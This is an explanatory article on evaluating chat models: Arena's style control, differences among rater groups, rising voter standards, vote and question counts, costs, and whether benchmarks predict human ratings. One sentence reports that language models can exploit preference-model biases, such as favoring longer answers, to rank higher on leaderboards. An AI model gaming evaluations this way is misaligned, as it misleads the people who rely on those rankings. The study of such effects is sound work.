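In 2024 some users of Arena wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked below their reputation. One possible explanation was the way the models presented their answers. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, tested this in *Does style matter?* (2024), a post that introduced style control.

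Style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for features of the two answers themselves. The first version used four: length, and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature f, the program calculates

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

and then rescales the result so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) is hardly longer than one of 500, and the formula gives 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and the formula gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

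The program then estimates the models' ratings and the effects of the features together. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in length. If A does better against B when A's answer is longer, the length term accounts for that advantage, and A's rating reflects the rest of its performance.

LMSYS published these coefficients:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
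|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than the other style features. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is included, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. If the features were rescaled by standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win an otherwise even contest about 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 rating points. The same difference in bold text would add about 3 points.

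These amounts can change a ranking. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are typically longer by one standard deviation. Style control subtracts 43 of those points for length, which leaves A with a lead of 27, or about 54% of votes. On the actual leaderboard, style control moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

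Arena had made style control the default by August 2025. That month it made an exception for its leaderboard of models that search the web, where style had different effects. Arena has also extended the method to control for how positive an answer sounds.

Whether any of this should count as bias is still debatable. People who ask a model to explain a pension scheme often want a full answer with clear headings, and a model that provides one serves them better. Style and content are also hard to separate. LMSYS points out that a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct, so the length coefficient partly measures quality. If so, style control penalizes models for explaining their reasoning.

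People also appear to reward presentation at the expense of content. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that the preference models used in training favor longer answers even when they are no better, and that language models can exploit such biases to rank higher on leaderboards. Some of the advantage of long answers is therefore probably unrelated to their quality.

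The published coefficients can't show how large that part is, because LMSYS only observed answers that models happened to write. Researchers could measure it with an experiment in which they pad an answer without changing its content and randomly assign which version raters see. LMSYS announced plans for such randomized trials in 2024. Without their results, an adjusted rating is an estimate of how often a model would win if both answers were equally long and formatted alike. A single length term also assumes that extra length helps as much in a toast as in a tax explanation, which seems unlikely.

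The choice between the two ratings should depend on what the evaluator wants to claim. The company selling career advice wants to know which answers customers prefer, including any preference for headings, so the ordinary rating suits it better. The adjusted rating is better for someone using votes as a rough sign of knowledge or reasoning. When the two differ a lot, as they did for Grok-2 mini, an evaluator should report both.

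### Different raters, different rankings

A Bradley–Terry rating averages over everyone who votes. Petrova and colleagues designed their study, HUMAINE, to find differences among voters that this average hides. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, which gives them a commercial interest in showing that carefully chosen raters matter, but also the means to test it. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Participants chose their own topics, talked to two of 28 anonymous models at once, and received £9 an hour. The researchers then weighted the results to match census figures.

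Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

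Some of this movement must be noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and could swap places by chance. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should affect the political and ethnic comparisons about as much as the age comparison. The extra movement by age is probably real, so votes from people in their twenties are probably a poor guide for a company whose customers are mostly retired.

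Petrova and colleagues also asked for five separate verdicts on each pair of models: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and the overall winner. Grok-3 came second for task performance but eighth for communication style. People declared a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner but 65% of the time on trust and safety.

The second figure doesn't show that the models were equally trustworthy. Raters can only answer questions on a rating form that their conversation gave them evidence about. Most participants were looking for information, on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, and few of those conversations would have prompted a model to do anything unsafe. Petrova and colleagues suggest that judging safety requires scenarios designed to test it.

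If age groups disagree, individuals may disagree even more. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted in at least 25 battles. They compared each user's ranking with the general one using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With Bradley–Terry ratings, the average correlation was 0.04, and for 57% of users the correlation was below 0.1. They conclude that general rankings fail to capture what most individuals prefer.

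However, this result rests on few votes per person. Users averaged 59 prompts each, spread over as many as 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a person's battles. A model that won all six would get an extremely high rating, even if the person only slightly preferred it. Two people with identical tastes could easily end up with very different rankings.

The study's Elo results suggest that this happened. With Elo ratings, which start every model at the same value and change by at most 32 points per battle, the average correlation was 0.43. Both methods used the same votes, so people's tastes can't explain the difference. The more likely explanation seems to be that Bradley–Terry ratings are more sensitive to luck when votes are scarce, though Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that they capture individual preferences more sensitively. Even 0.43 may understate how far people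 agree, since random error in a personal ranking usually lowers its correlation with anything else.

A better test would split each person's votes in half and rank the models separately on each half. If the two rankings agree with each other more than with the overall ranking, the person has stable preferences that differ from the overall ones. To handle small samples, HUMAINE instead pulled each group's ratings toward the overall ratings unless the votes gave good evidence of a difference. So far, there is fairly good evidence that age groups prefer different models, but only weak evidence that each person needs a separate ranking.

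### Standards that rise over time

Users often complain that a chat model has become worse. Sometimes the developer has changed it, but users may also have come to expect more. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues looked only at models that could not have changed. These were either dated versions that developers promise not to alter or models that anyone can download and keep. Arena matched two such models 1,260,967 times between May 2023 and August 2024.

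For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The choice between the two answers was much steadier. In 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. It had fallen during 2023, but the data from that year cover few votes and a small set of early models.

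A voter can choose between two answers just by comparing them, but rejecting both requires comparing the better one with some idea of what is acceptable. That idea can change as people get used to better models.

Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise. It was almost as large after they adjusted for language, subject and difficulty, and it was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts, so harder questions explain little of it. The rise also appeared for downloadable models, which counts against the explanation that developers had changed how they ran their models. Changes to Arena's website didn't account for it either. The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been.

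The data did not include the text of the prompts, so questions may have become harder in ways the difficulty labels missed. The most direct check, which used prompts that recur often, gave a similar estimate of 1.61 points a month, but it had too few votes to rule out no change. Voters may also have become better at noticing flaws rather than less willing to forgive them, though either change would mean they judged the same answers more harshly.

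The effect is large enough to hide real progress. Based on the ratings, an average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles in August 2024, up from 19.4% in May 2023, so someone who looked only at the rejections would have concluded that chat models had not improved.

Comparisons between studies have the same problem. In the 2025 data that Jung and colleagues used, ties and "both are bad" votes together made up 27.5% of votes, down from almost 36% in the earlier period. Voters might have become more lenient, or the models might have become better or easier to tell apart. The totals alone can't show which without unchanged models in both datasets.

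Chen and colleagues propose keeping some frozen models in the evaluation to measure how much people's standards change. Suppose people reject 15% of a company's comparisons in January and 22% in June, while rejections of frozen pairs rise by 6 points. Changing standards would then explain 6 points of the company's 7-point increase, leaving 1 point to be explained by something else. To test the method, Chen and colleagues took 18 frozen models and corrected each one's rejection rate using only battles that did not involve it. The correction reduced the average monthly rise in rejections from 1.40 points to 0.19. Without it, 17 of the 18 models would have seemed to be getting worse.

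Ratings from pairwise votes also need a fixed reference, because only the gaps between them mean anything. If a leaderboard sets the average rating to 1000, an old model's rating falls whenever better models join, even if it still wins as often against its old opponents. To prevent this, in November 2026 Arena began tying the scores on its leaderboard for AI agents to a set of established models, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. The reference models also have to stay available. No number of votes can put the models of 2023 and 2026 on one scale unless some of those votes connect the two groups, either directly or through a chain of other models.

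Frozen models still answer new prompts each month, so Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter reference, a set of saved prompts and answers that never changes. Each quarter, the company could show raters the same saved career questions and answers alongside the new ones. For each new comparison, it could also ask raters which answer is better and whether each is good enough. It should keep the uncorrected figures too, because customers whose expectations have risen will judge the product by their current standards.

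## How many votes or test questions are needed, and what they cost

The company that sells career advice has to decide how many comparisons to pay for, which depends mostly on how small a difference it wants to detect. The number of questions a benchmark needs depends on the same thing, so we can partly calculate whether benchmarks are cheaper and more precise than human ratings.

### How many votes a comparison needs

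If two models are equally popular and 100 people vote, the result will rarely be exactly 50–50. With n votes, one model's share typically differs from its true value by about 0.5/√n, the standard error. For 100 votes this is 5 percentage points, so a 56–44 result could easily be luck.

By convention, evaluators call a result significant if two equally popular models would produce one at least as lopsided less than 5% of the time. The observed share then has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. But if the true margin δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed share would fall short about half the time. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference (a power of 90%), the true margin has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger:

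δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives the number of decisive votes:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

| True split of decisive votes | Margin δ | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 10 points | 263 |
| 55–45 | 5 points | 1,052 |
| 53–47 | 3 points | 2,922 |
| 52–48 | 2 points | 6,575 |
| 51–49 | 1 point | 26,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. With only 200 votes, a study would miss a true 55–45 preference about 70% of the time, so an inconclusive result is poor evidence that two models are equally good. To claim that they are, the company would need enough votes to rule out every difference it cares about.

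The formula leaves out votes that pick no winner. These made up 27.5% of Arena's 2025 votes, and at that rate it takes about 1,450 comparisons to get 1,052 decisive votes. The formula also assumes that votes are independent. Ten votes from one rater who always favors the terser model give less information than ten votes from different people. If each rater casts ten votes, even a correlation of 0.05 between one rater's votes would raise the number of votes needed by 45%.

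Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends the formula and reports that correlation between votes hardly matters on Arena. But Lee grouped the votes by prompt, and for any given pair of models almost every prompt had only one vote, so the check could not have found correlation between votes by the same person.

Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In the paper's example, one model gets 56% of 50 votes, so δ is 0.06 and the full study needs 731 votes. However, the standard error with 50 votes is 7 points, so the model's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. It is safer to start from the smallest margin that would change the decision. If the company would switch models for a 55–45 preference but not for 52–48, it needs about 1,050 decisive votes.

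The company should also decide in advance how many votes to collect. Someone who checks the votes every evening and stops at the first significant result will declare false winners far more than 5% of the time. Some statistical methods allow continuous checking, but they need more data. Kotawala (2026) calculated in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that one such method would need 2.15 times as many questions on a large benchmark.

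### Small gaps on Arena

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on Arena, ranked Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1507 points and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505. By the rating formula, a 2-point lead means winning 50.3% of decisive votes, and detecting it would take about 317,000 votes between the two models. Muse Spark 1.1 was tenth with 1492 points, 15 behind first place. A gap that size corresponds to 52.2% of votes and would take about 5,650 votes to detect.

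Arena can compare two models with fewer direct votes because its ratings also use battles against other opponents. Those battles provide weaker evidence per vote, since an indirect comparison combines the errors of two ratings. If the opponents are well measured and similar in strength, each model needs roughly twice as many votes as the pair would need head to head, or about 11,300 votes per model for the 15-point gap and 634,000 for the 2-point gap. But each vote also helps rank the model against all the others on the leaderboard.

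Fable had 27,189 votes and Muse Spark had 24,064, which is plenty to detect a 15-point gap. Arena gave each rating a margin of error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the gap has a margin of error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so Fable's true lead was probably between 8 and 22 points. Its 2-point lead over Opus had a margin of error of about 6 points, so Fable could easily have been behind.

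Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects that pooling votes into a single rating discards information specific to each pair of models. A company choosing between two models therefore has good reason to pay for votes that compare them directly.

Fable's rating became more precise as votes accumulated, as IT之家's July report, its August report and the later ones show:

| Week ending | Rating | Margin of error | Votes |
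|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2026 | 1505 | ±8 | 7,252 |
| 2 August 2026 | 1509 | ±6 | 17,799 |
| 6 September 2026 | 1507 | ±5 | 27,189 |
| 29 November 2026 | 1504 | ±4 | 45,277 |

In theory, four times as many votes should halve the margin of error. Here it took about six times as many, perhaps because the opponents' ratings are uncertain too.

By the last week of November, Google had the top two places. IT之家's report for that week lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 (±10, from 4,255 votes) and Gemini 4 Argon at 1520 (±5, from 28,856 votes). The 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 11, so first place was undecided. Settling it would take about 26,000 decisive votes between the two models. Since IT之家's report for the week before, Argon had gained only about 1,660 votes, spread over all its opponents, and Carbon had gained none.

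### Whether the choice of prompts can save votes

Lee examined 34 pairs of models that had at least 200 decisive votes each on Arena. In six (17.6%), the margin was 10 points or less. The median margin was 32 points, which 26 votes can detect. The best models are now much closer together. In the November table, the top 30 lie within 45 rating points, which corresponds to a 56–44 split at most. Every pair among them would therefore count as a near-tie by Lee's standard.

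Lee proves a limit on how much concentrating on the most revealing prompts can help an evaluator save votes in a close contest. Suppose prompts come in several types, such as code, letters and jokes, and each type makes up a known share of use. An evaluator who gives letters less than their share of votes may miss a difference that appears mainly in letters. If the evaluator doesn't know where the difference lies, the safest plan is to give each type votes in proportion to its share. No other plan can guarantee a result that is better by more than a constant factor.

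This is a worst-case result. If a few types of prompt account for most of the difference, collecting some votes on every type and the rest on the types with the largest margins can still help. When Lee tried this on existing Arena votes, it didn't help. On human votes about the fixed prompts of MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, but most pairs showed no gain.

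Even when concentrating the votes works, it changes what the evaluator learns. If model A writes better code and model B writes better letters, the evaluator may find a difference even though customers as a whole have no preference. The evaluator would have to reweight the results before claiming anything about overall preference.

Lee also argues that carefully chosen prompts make models easier to tell apart. For pairs of models that appeared in both datasets, results varied more from prompt to prompt on Arena than on MT-Bench, with variances of 0.102 and 0.066, a ratio of about 1.5. But Arena has only one vote per prompt, so its figure includes disagreement between voters, which can't be separated from differences between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per prompt, so Lee could measure that disagreement separately, at 0.015. Adding it to MT-Bench's variance gives 0.081 and reduces the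 ratio to about 1.3.

The margins don't clearly support the argument either:

| Position among pairs, from closest to most lopsided | Arena: margin and votes needed | MT-Bench: margin and votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 8.2 points, 395 votes | 4.7 points, 1,175 votes |
| 25th percentile | 19.0 points, 73 votes | 18.7 points, 75 votes |
| Median | 32.1 points, 26 votes | 28.5 points, 32 votes |

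MT-Bench needs more votes in every row, and about three times as many for the closest pairs, whereas it should need fewer if curated prompts made differences easier to detect. However, it had only 15 pairs, so its 10th percentile depends on one or two of them, and Lee's estimate of the uncertainty runs from 0.7 to 23 points. Another comparison in the paper, with exactly 50 votes per pair, favored MT-Bench. These data don't establish that good prompts help, though they plausibly do, since a greeting like "hi there" gives a better model little chance to show that it is better.

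### Error bars on a benchmark score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. This assumption matters when someone cares about more than those exact questions. A company that uses a medical exam to choose a model, for example, cares about medical questions in general, and a different sample of them would have given a different score.

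Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Both get the same 760 right and the same 140 wrong. Only B is right on 60 of the remaining questions, and only A is right on the other 40, so A scores 80% and B scores 82%.

The standard error of the 2-point gap depends on the 100 questions where the models' results differed, because the 900 on which they did equally well are no evidence that either is better. That standard error is about √(60 + 40)/1,000, or 1.0 point, so the gap is twice its standard error and just significant at the 5% level. If the evaluator instead treats the two scores as unrelated, their standard errors of 1.26 and 1.21 points combine to √(1.26² + 1.21²), or about 1.75 points, and the gap looks like noise.

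It is a borderline case, since an exact calculation gives a probability of 5.7%. Kotawala found a similar disagreement between tests in a real comparison of two small open models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their scores were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, a gap that was significant by an approximate test but not by an exact one.

The number of questions needed follows from the same reasoning as the number of votes. For a small gap g between two models that disagree on a share d of the questions, 90% power requires

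n ≈ 10.5 × d/g²

With d = 0.1 and g = 0.02, the evaluator needs about 2,600 questions. A 1,000-question test would detect the 2-point gap only about half the time. Without pairing, the number needed rises to about 8,100. The vote formula is a special case of this one, in which d is 1 because every decisive vote favors one model over the other, and g is 2δ, the gap between their vote shares.

Miller estimates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. Many popular tests are smaller. Kotawala compared small open models in 40 ways and found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. (The paper describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but it already allows for pairing.)

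These calculations assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. When Miller treated passages as the independent units, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

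Kotawala applied a similar correction to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. In a top ten of open models, four of the nine pairs of neighbors were too close for a test of that size to separate with 80% power. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters, the number rose to six. The fourth model led the fifth by 6.6 points, a gap that 432 independent questions could detect, but the lead came largely from particular subjects.

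That correction, with its larger error, is appropriate if the claim is about knowledge in general, because the model might lose its lead on 14 other subjects. If the evaluator wants to know only which model is better across the 14 subjects tested, the subjects are fixed and the 6.6-point lead stands.

### Repeated runs and different wordings

A chat model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, because it chooses its words partly at random. The evaluator can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results, but repetition doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice removes a third of the variance, asking six times removes five-ninths, and no number of repeats removes more than two-thirds.

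Wang measured noise on many benchmarks and found that, when two models answered the same questions, the noise between runs was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the overall scores from one run of each model can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Pairing the models' results by question, or averaging each model's results over repeated runs, reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Many published comparisons therefore leave much of the information in their tests unused.

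Repeated runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined a coding test with 99 problems, each run five times. Treating these as 495 independent results makes the error bars far too narrow. When the researchers accounted for the five runs sharing each problem, the error bars were about twice as wide, and 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

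Most of the variation in that study came from differences between problems. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang, because the study's error bars were for single models. Much of the variation in a single model's results exists because some problems are hard for every model, and pairing, which compares models on the same problems, removes that part. The remaining variation can easily be mostly noise between runs.

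The wording of the instructions and the rule for finding the answer in the model's text are also sources of error. Changing either can affect every question at once, so adding questions does not average the error out. If a new phrasing typically moves a score by 1 point on a test of 1,000 questions, it will do the same on a test of 10,000. The evaluator has to try several wordings and report how much the gap between the models changes. Pairing helps only if both models react to the wording in the same way.

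Software can do most of these calculations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates clustered error bars and the number of questions needed. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, because comparing every pair on a long leaderboard will produce some significant gaps by chance.

### When a benchmark stops separating models

People call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to 100%, which makes them harder to tell apart. Suppose one model makes half as many mistakes as another. If they score 90% and 80%, about 260 questions are enough to detect the difference, even without pairing. If they score 99% and 98%, it takes about 3,100. On a 1,000-question test, those last two models would make 10 and 20 mistakes, so a few errors in the answer key could decide which ranked higher.

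Models can also have nearly equal scores well below 100%. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, the sixth and seventh models were only 0.08 points apart, and both were more than 11 points behind the leader. Telling the two apart would take over ten million questions.

Votes have no maximum score, but they can lose precision in much the same way. In Arena's late November rankings, the top ten models spanned 26 points in the general ranking and 77 in the ranking for front-end development (building web pages and similar interfaces). Detecting the difference between first and tenth place would take about 1,900 direct votes in the general ranking and 220 in the front-end ranking. The comparison is rough because the two lists contain different models, but it suggests that many everyday prompts are now too easy to separate the best models, while web page tasks can still separate them.

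The obvious remedy is harder tasks. They usually take longer to complete, however, and that makes them more expensive.

### What the evidence costs

The Berkeley students needed about four minutes per comparison. At that speed and HUMAINE's rate of £9 an hour, the 1,450 comparisons needed to detect a 55–45 preference would take 97 hours and cost about £870. Detecting a 51–49 preference would take about 36,000 comparisons and cost about £22,000. With a panel of doctors paid £60 an hour, the smaller study would cost £5,800. These figures leave out recruitment fees and the cost of running the models. An evaluator can get a more precise estimate from a small number of human votes by combining them with scores from an LLM judge.

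Short-answer tests are much cheaper. According to IT之家's November table, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At 200 tokens per question and 1,000 per answer, a test of 2,600 questions would cost about $108. The same test could cost about $20 with Gemini 4 Neon. Marking the answers adds almost nothing. Good questions can be expensive to write, but that work is done once, whereas a company has to collect new votes for every new model.

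Evaluators can often shorten such tests drastically, according to evidence reviewed in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, a research group that studies evaluation. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* tested 30 models on 42 sets of tasks, at a total cost of roughly $100,000. Later researchers found that they could get nearly the same ranking with 1/100 to 1/200 of the computing. Another team cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate a model's full score to within about 2 points.

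This works because the same questions have already gone to many models, so researchers know which ones tend to separate good models from bad. Arena's prompts hardly ever repeat, so it has no such record. But a short test that reproduces a ranking of very unequal models may not separate two close ones, because an error of 2 points matters little when models are 20 points apart but can reverse their order when they are 1 point apart. Wang also warns that with so much noise between runs, a handful of questions can't give a reliable result. A sensible compromise is to use a short test to discard weak models and the full test to compare the rest.

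Agent benchmarks, with their many-step tasks, are harder to shorten. The EvalEval article reports that choosing tasks of medium difficulty reduces the cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 per run on average, but the cost of putting one agent through a whole benchmark varies enormously:

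| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Research questions that require tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. On one test of web browsing, an agent that cost $1,577 completed 40% of the tasks, while another completed 42% for $171.

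It also doesn't give much precision. If two agents disagree on a fifth of the 50 software problems, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 6 points, so the evaluator could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more. Repeating the runs would help, but eight runs of everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Single runs can also overstate reliability. The EvalEval article cites an agent that succeeded on 60% of customer-service tasks in a single run, but on only 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

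Benchmarks are still cheap when a model can answer in one step and a program can mark the answer. Most tests of factual knowledge and school mathematics work this way, and a few hundred dollars buys more precision on them than most evaluators need. Benchmarks with long agent tasks can be expensive. One expensive run of GAIA costs more than all the votes the career-advice company needs to detect a 55–45 preference.

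## Checking whether benchmark scores predict human ratings

A short-answer benchmark costs about $100 to run on a new model, while enough votes to detect a 51–49 preference cost about £22,000. If benchmark scores predicted the votes, the company selling career advice could run a benchmark on every new version of its model and ask people only occasionally. An evaluator can test how well scores predict ratings, which is called criterion validity, by calculating the correlation between benchmark scores and human ratings across several models. This can be a rank correlation or an ordinary one, which measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line.

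### Four sizes of Llama 2

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Meta had trained all four on 2 trillion tokens of text and then tuned them for conversation in much the same way.

Paid raters compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 (strong preference for Llama) to 7 (strong preference for GPT-3.5). The study had 11,291 single-turn samples and 2,081 multi-turn ones, and at least three of its 2,104 raters judged each sample. The prompts included requests for a minestrone recipe and for a friendlier way to tell someone to stop parking in the writer's space, and one category was job search and career advice. Averaging the judgments by type of conversation gave each model 55 human scores.

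Each model also had 160 benchmark scores, counting the parts and variants of a benchmark separately. For example, MMLU contributes 57 scores, one per subject, and GSM8K contributes four.

Most benchmark scores correlated strongly with most human scores. The best predictors included the MMLU questions on nutrition and sociology. The second-best was a task called Resisting Correction, which tests whether a model will follow an instruction that goes against its habits. There were two groups of exceptions:

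- Safety, adversarial harmfulness and adversarial dishonesty correlated negatively with most benchmarks, so the models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower human scores there.
- Language assistance and open question answering had correlations near zero, although some of the benchmarks also consisted of open questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to predict the human scores from the benchmark scores. They fitted a linear regression, which uses a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, to three of the models and used it to predict the human scores of the fourth. They repeated this with each model left out in turn, and most predictions came close to the actual scores. They conclude that benchmarks can serve as fast and cheap substitutes for human evaluation. But they warn that the result may not apply to other models or other kinds of evaluation, because the sample is small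 and the method assumes linearity.

### What four models can establish

The warning deserves more weight than the conclusion, because chance often produces high correlations when there are only four models. If two sets of scores are unrelated and roughly normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. One in five will be above 0.8 or below −0.8, and a correlation has to be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Rank correlations can't reach that level, because four models have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated measures will give identical or exactly opposite orders one time in twelve.

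Schaeffer and colleagues found that every human score correlated, positively or negatively, with at least some benchmarks, which they call promising. But even if 160 benchmarks were all unrelated to a human score, about eight would have correlations with it above 0.95 or below -0.95 by chance.

Chance does not explain the main result, however. Correlations between unrelated scores would have been spread evenly from −1 to 1, but most of the observed correlations were high and positive. More likely, the four models differ mainly in size. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, if benchmark scores and human ratings both rise with model size, they will correlate with each other and with the disk space the models take up.

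Suppose raters gave the four models 40, 45, 52 and 57 points. Without any benchmark, the number of parameters would have a correlation of 0.95 with those ratings, and its logarithm more than 0.99. The 160 benchmark scores and 55 human scores make 8,800 pairs, but their correlations all come from the same four models and largely repeat the fact that larger models score higher.

The paper also analyzes the full table of correlations with singular value decomposition, a technique that shows how many independent patterns it takes to reproduce a table. Schaeffer and colleagues found three and interpreted them as a general ability plus subtler factors, one of them related to safety. But a table based on four models can't contain more than three patterns. A correlation uses only each model's distance from the test's average, and the four distances always add up to zero. If three models are at −10,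 −3 and +4, the fourth has to be at +9. Each test therefore supplies only three independent numbers, so random scores would also have given three patterns.

The regressions have a similar problem. With about 150 benchmark scores and only three models to fit, countless sets of weights reproduce the three human scores perfectly. The usual method picks the set with the smallest weights. Its prediction for the fourth model is then a weighted mix of the other three models' human scores. The benchmarks affect only the proportions of that mix, which are the same for every type of conversation.

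Size alone could supply such a mix. On a logarithmic scale, 34 billion is 57% of the way from 13 billion to 70 billion. If raters gave the 13-billion model 40 points and the 70-billion model 54, a prediction based only on size would give the 34-billion model 48. Schaeffer and colleagues plot both kinds of scores against the computing used in training, but they don't report how well size alone predicts the human scores, so their regressions are not evidence that benchmarks improve on that prediction.

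The study shows that, within one model family, larger models tended to do better both on benchmarks and with raters, except in a few categories such as safety. A company choosing between a 7-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model could use this result, though it would probably have expected it already.

### Ten models of the same size

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which model size can't be the explanation. They gave ten AI agents the same NVIDIA base model, which had about 30 billion parameters and could continue text but had not yet learned to answer people. Each agent had up to six days to turn it into an assistant, using data and training methods of its own choice. The researchers named each resulting model after its agent, so the Astra-trained model is the one that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced.

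They tested the ten assistants on 20 benchmarks, 16 for capability and four for safety. They measured what the paper calls benchmark progress on a scale where 0% is the base model's score and 100% is the score of NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own assistant made from the same base. Each model's overall figure is its median progress over 12 of the capability benchmarks. These medians ranged from 32% to 76%.

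The human ratings came from visitors to a San Francisco conference and a website, who wrote their own questions and voted on anonymous pairs of answers. After checks for careless voting and the removal of comparisons involving web search, 795 votes remained. The ratings had margins of error of about 50 points, so neighboring models were often too close to separate.

| Measure | Rank correlation with human rating |
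|---|---|
| WildBench (chat prompts, LLM judge) | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard (chat prompts, LLM judge) | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| Median length of answers | 0.78 |
| GPQA | 0.77 |
| Overall benchmark progress | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

With ten models, a rank correlation has to be beyond about 0.65 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the correlations in the top six rows are significant. They are much better evidence than the Llama study's, because these ten models had the same number of parameters and the same starting point.

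The length of a model's answers predicted its rating slightly better than its median progress across 12 benchmarks did. When the researchers used style control to adjust the ratings for length and formatting, answer length and benchmark progress each had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings.

Voters chose the longer answer in 72% of decisive votes. The share was 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. As on Arena, length may partly reflect quality, since some of the weakest models often gave very short answers. When Huang and colleagues estimated the effects of length, lists, headers and bold text together, their estimate for length was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

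The low correlations for competition mathematics also need careful interpretation. AIME 2026 has 30 problems, and eight of the ten models scored between 0% and 11.2%, a range of only three or four problems. The test is too hard to rank these models, so the correlations could be low even if mathematical skill matters to voters.

The Muse-trained model was the exception. It scored 66.7% on AIME but came eighth in the style-adjusted human ratings. Its agent had trained it on long chains of reasoning, which help with competition problems, but in conversation the reasoning sometimes used up the space allowed for the answer.

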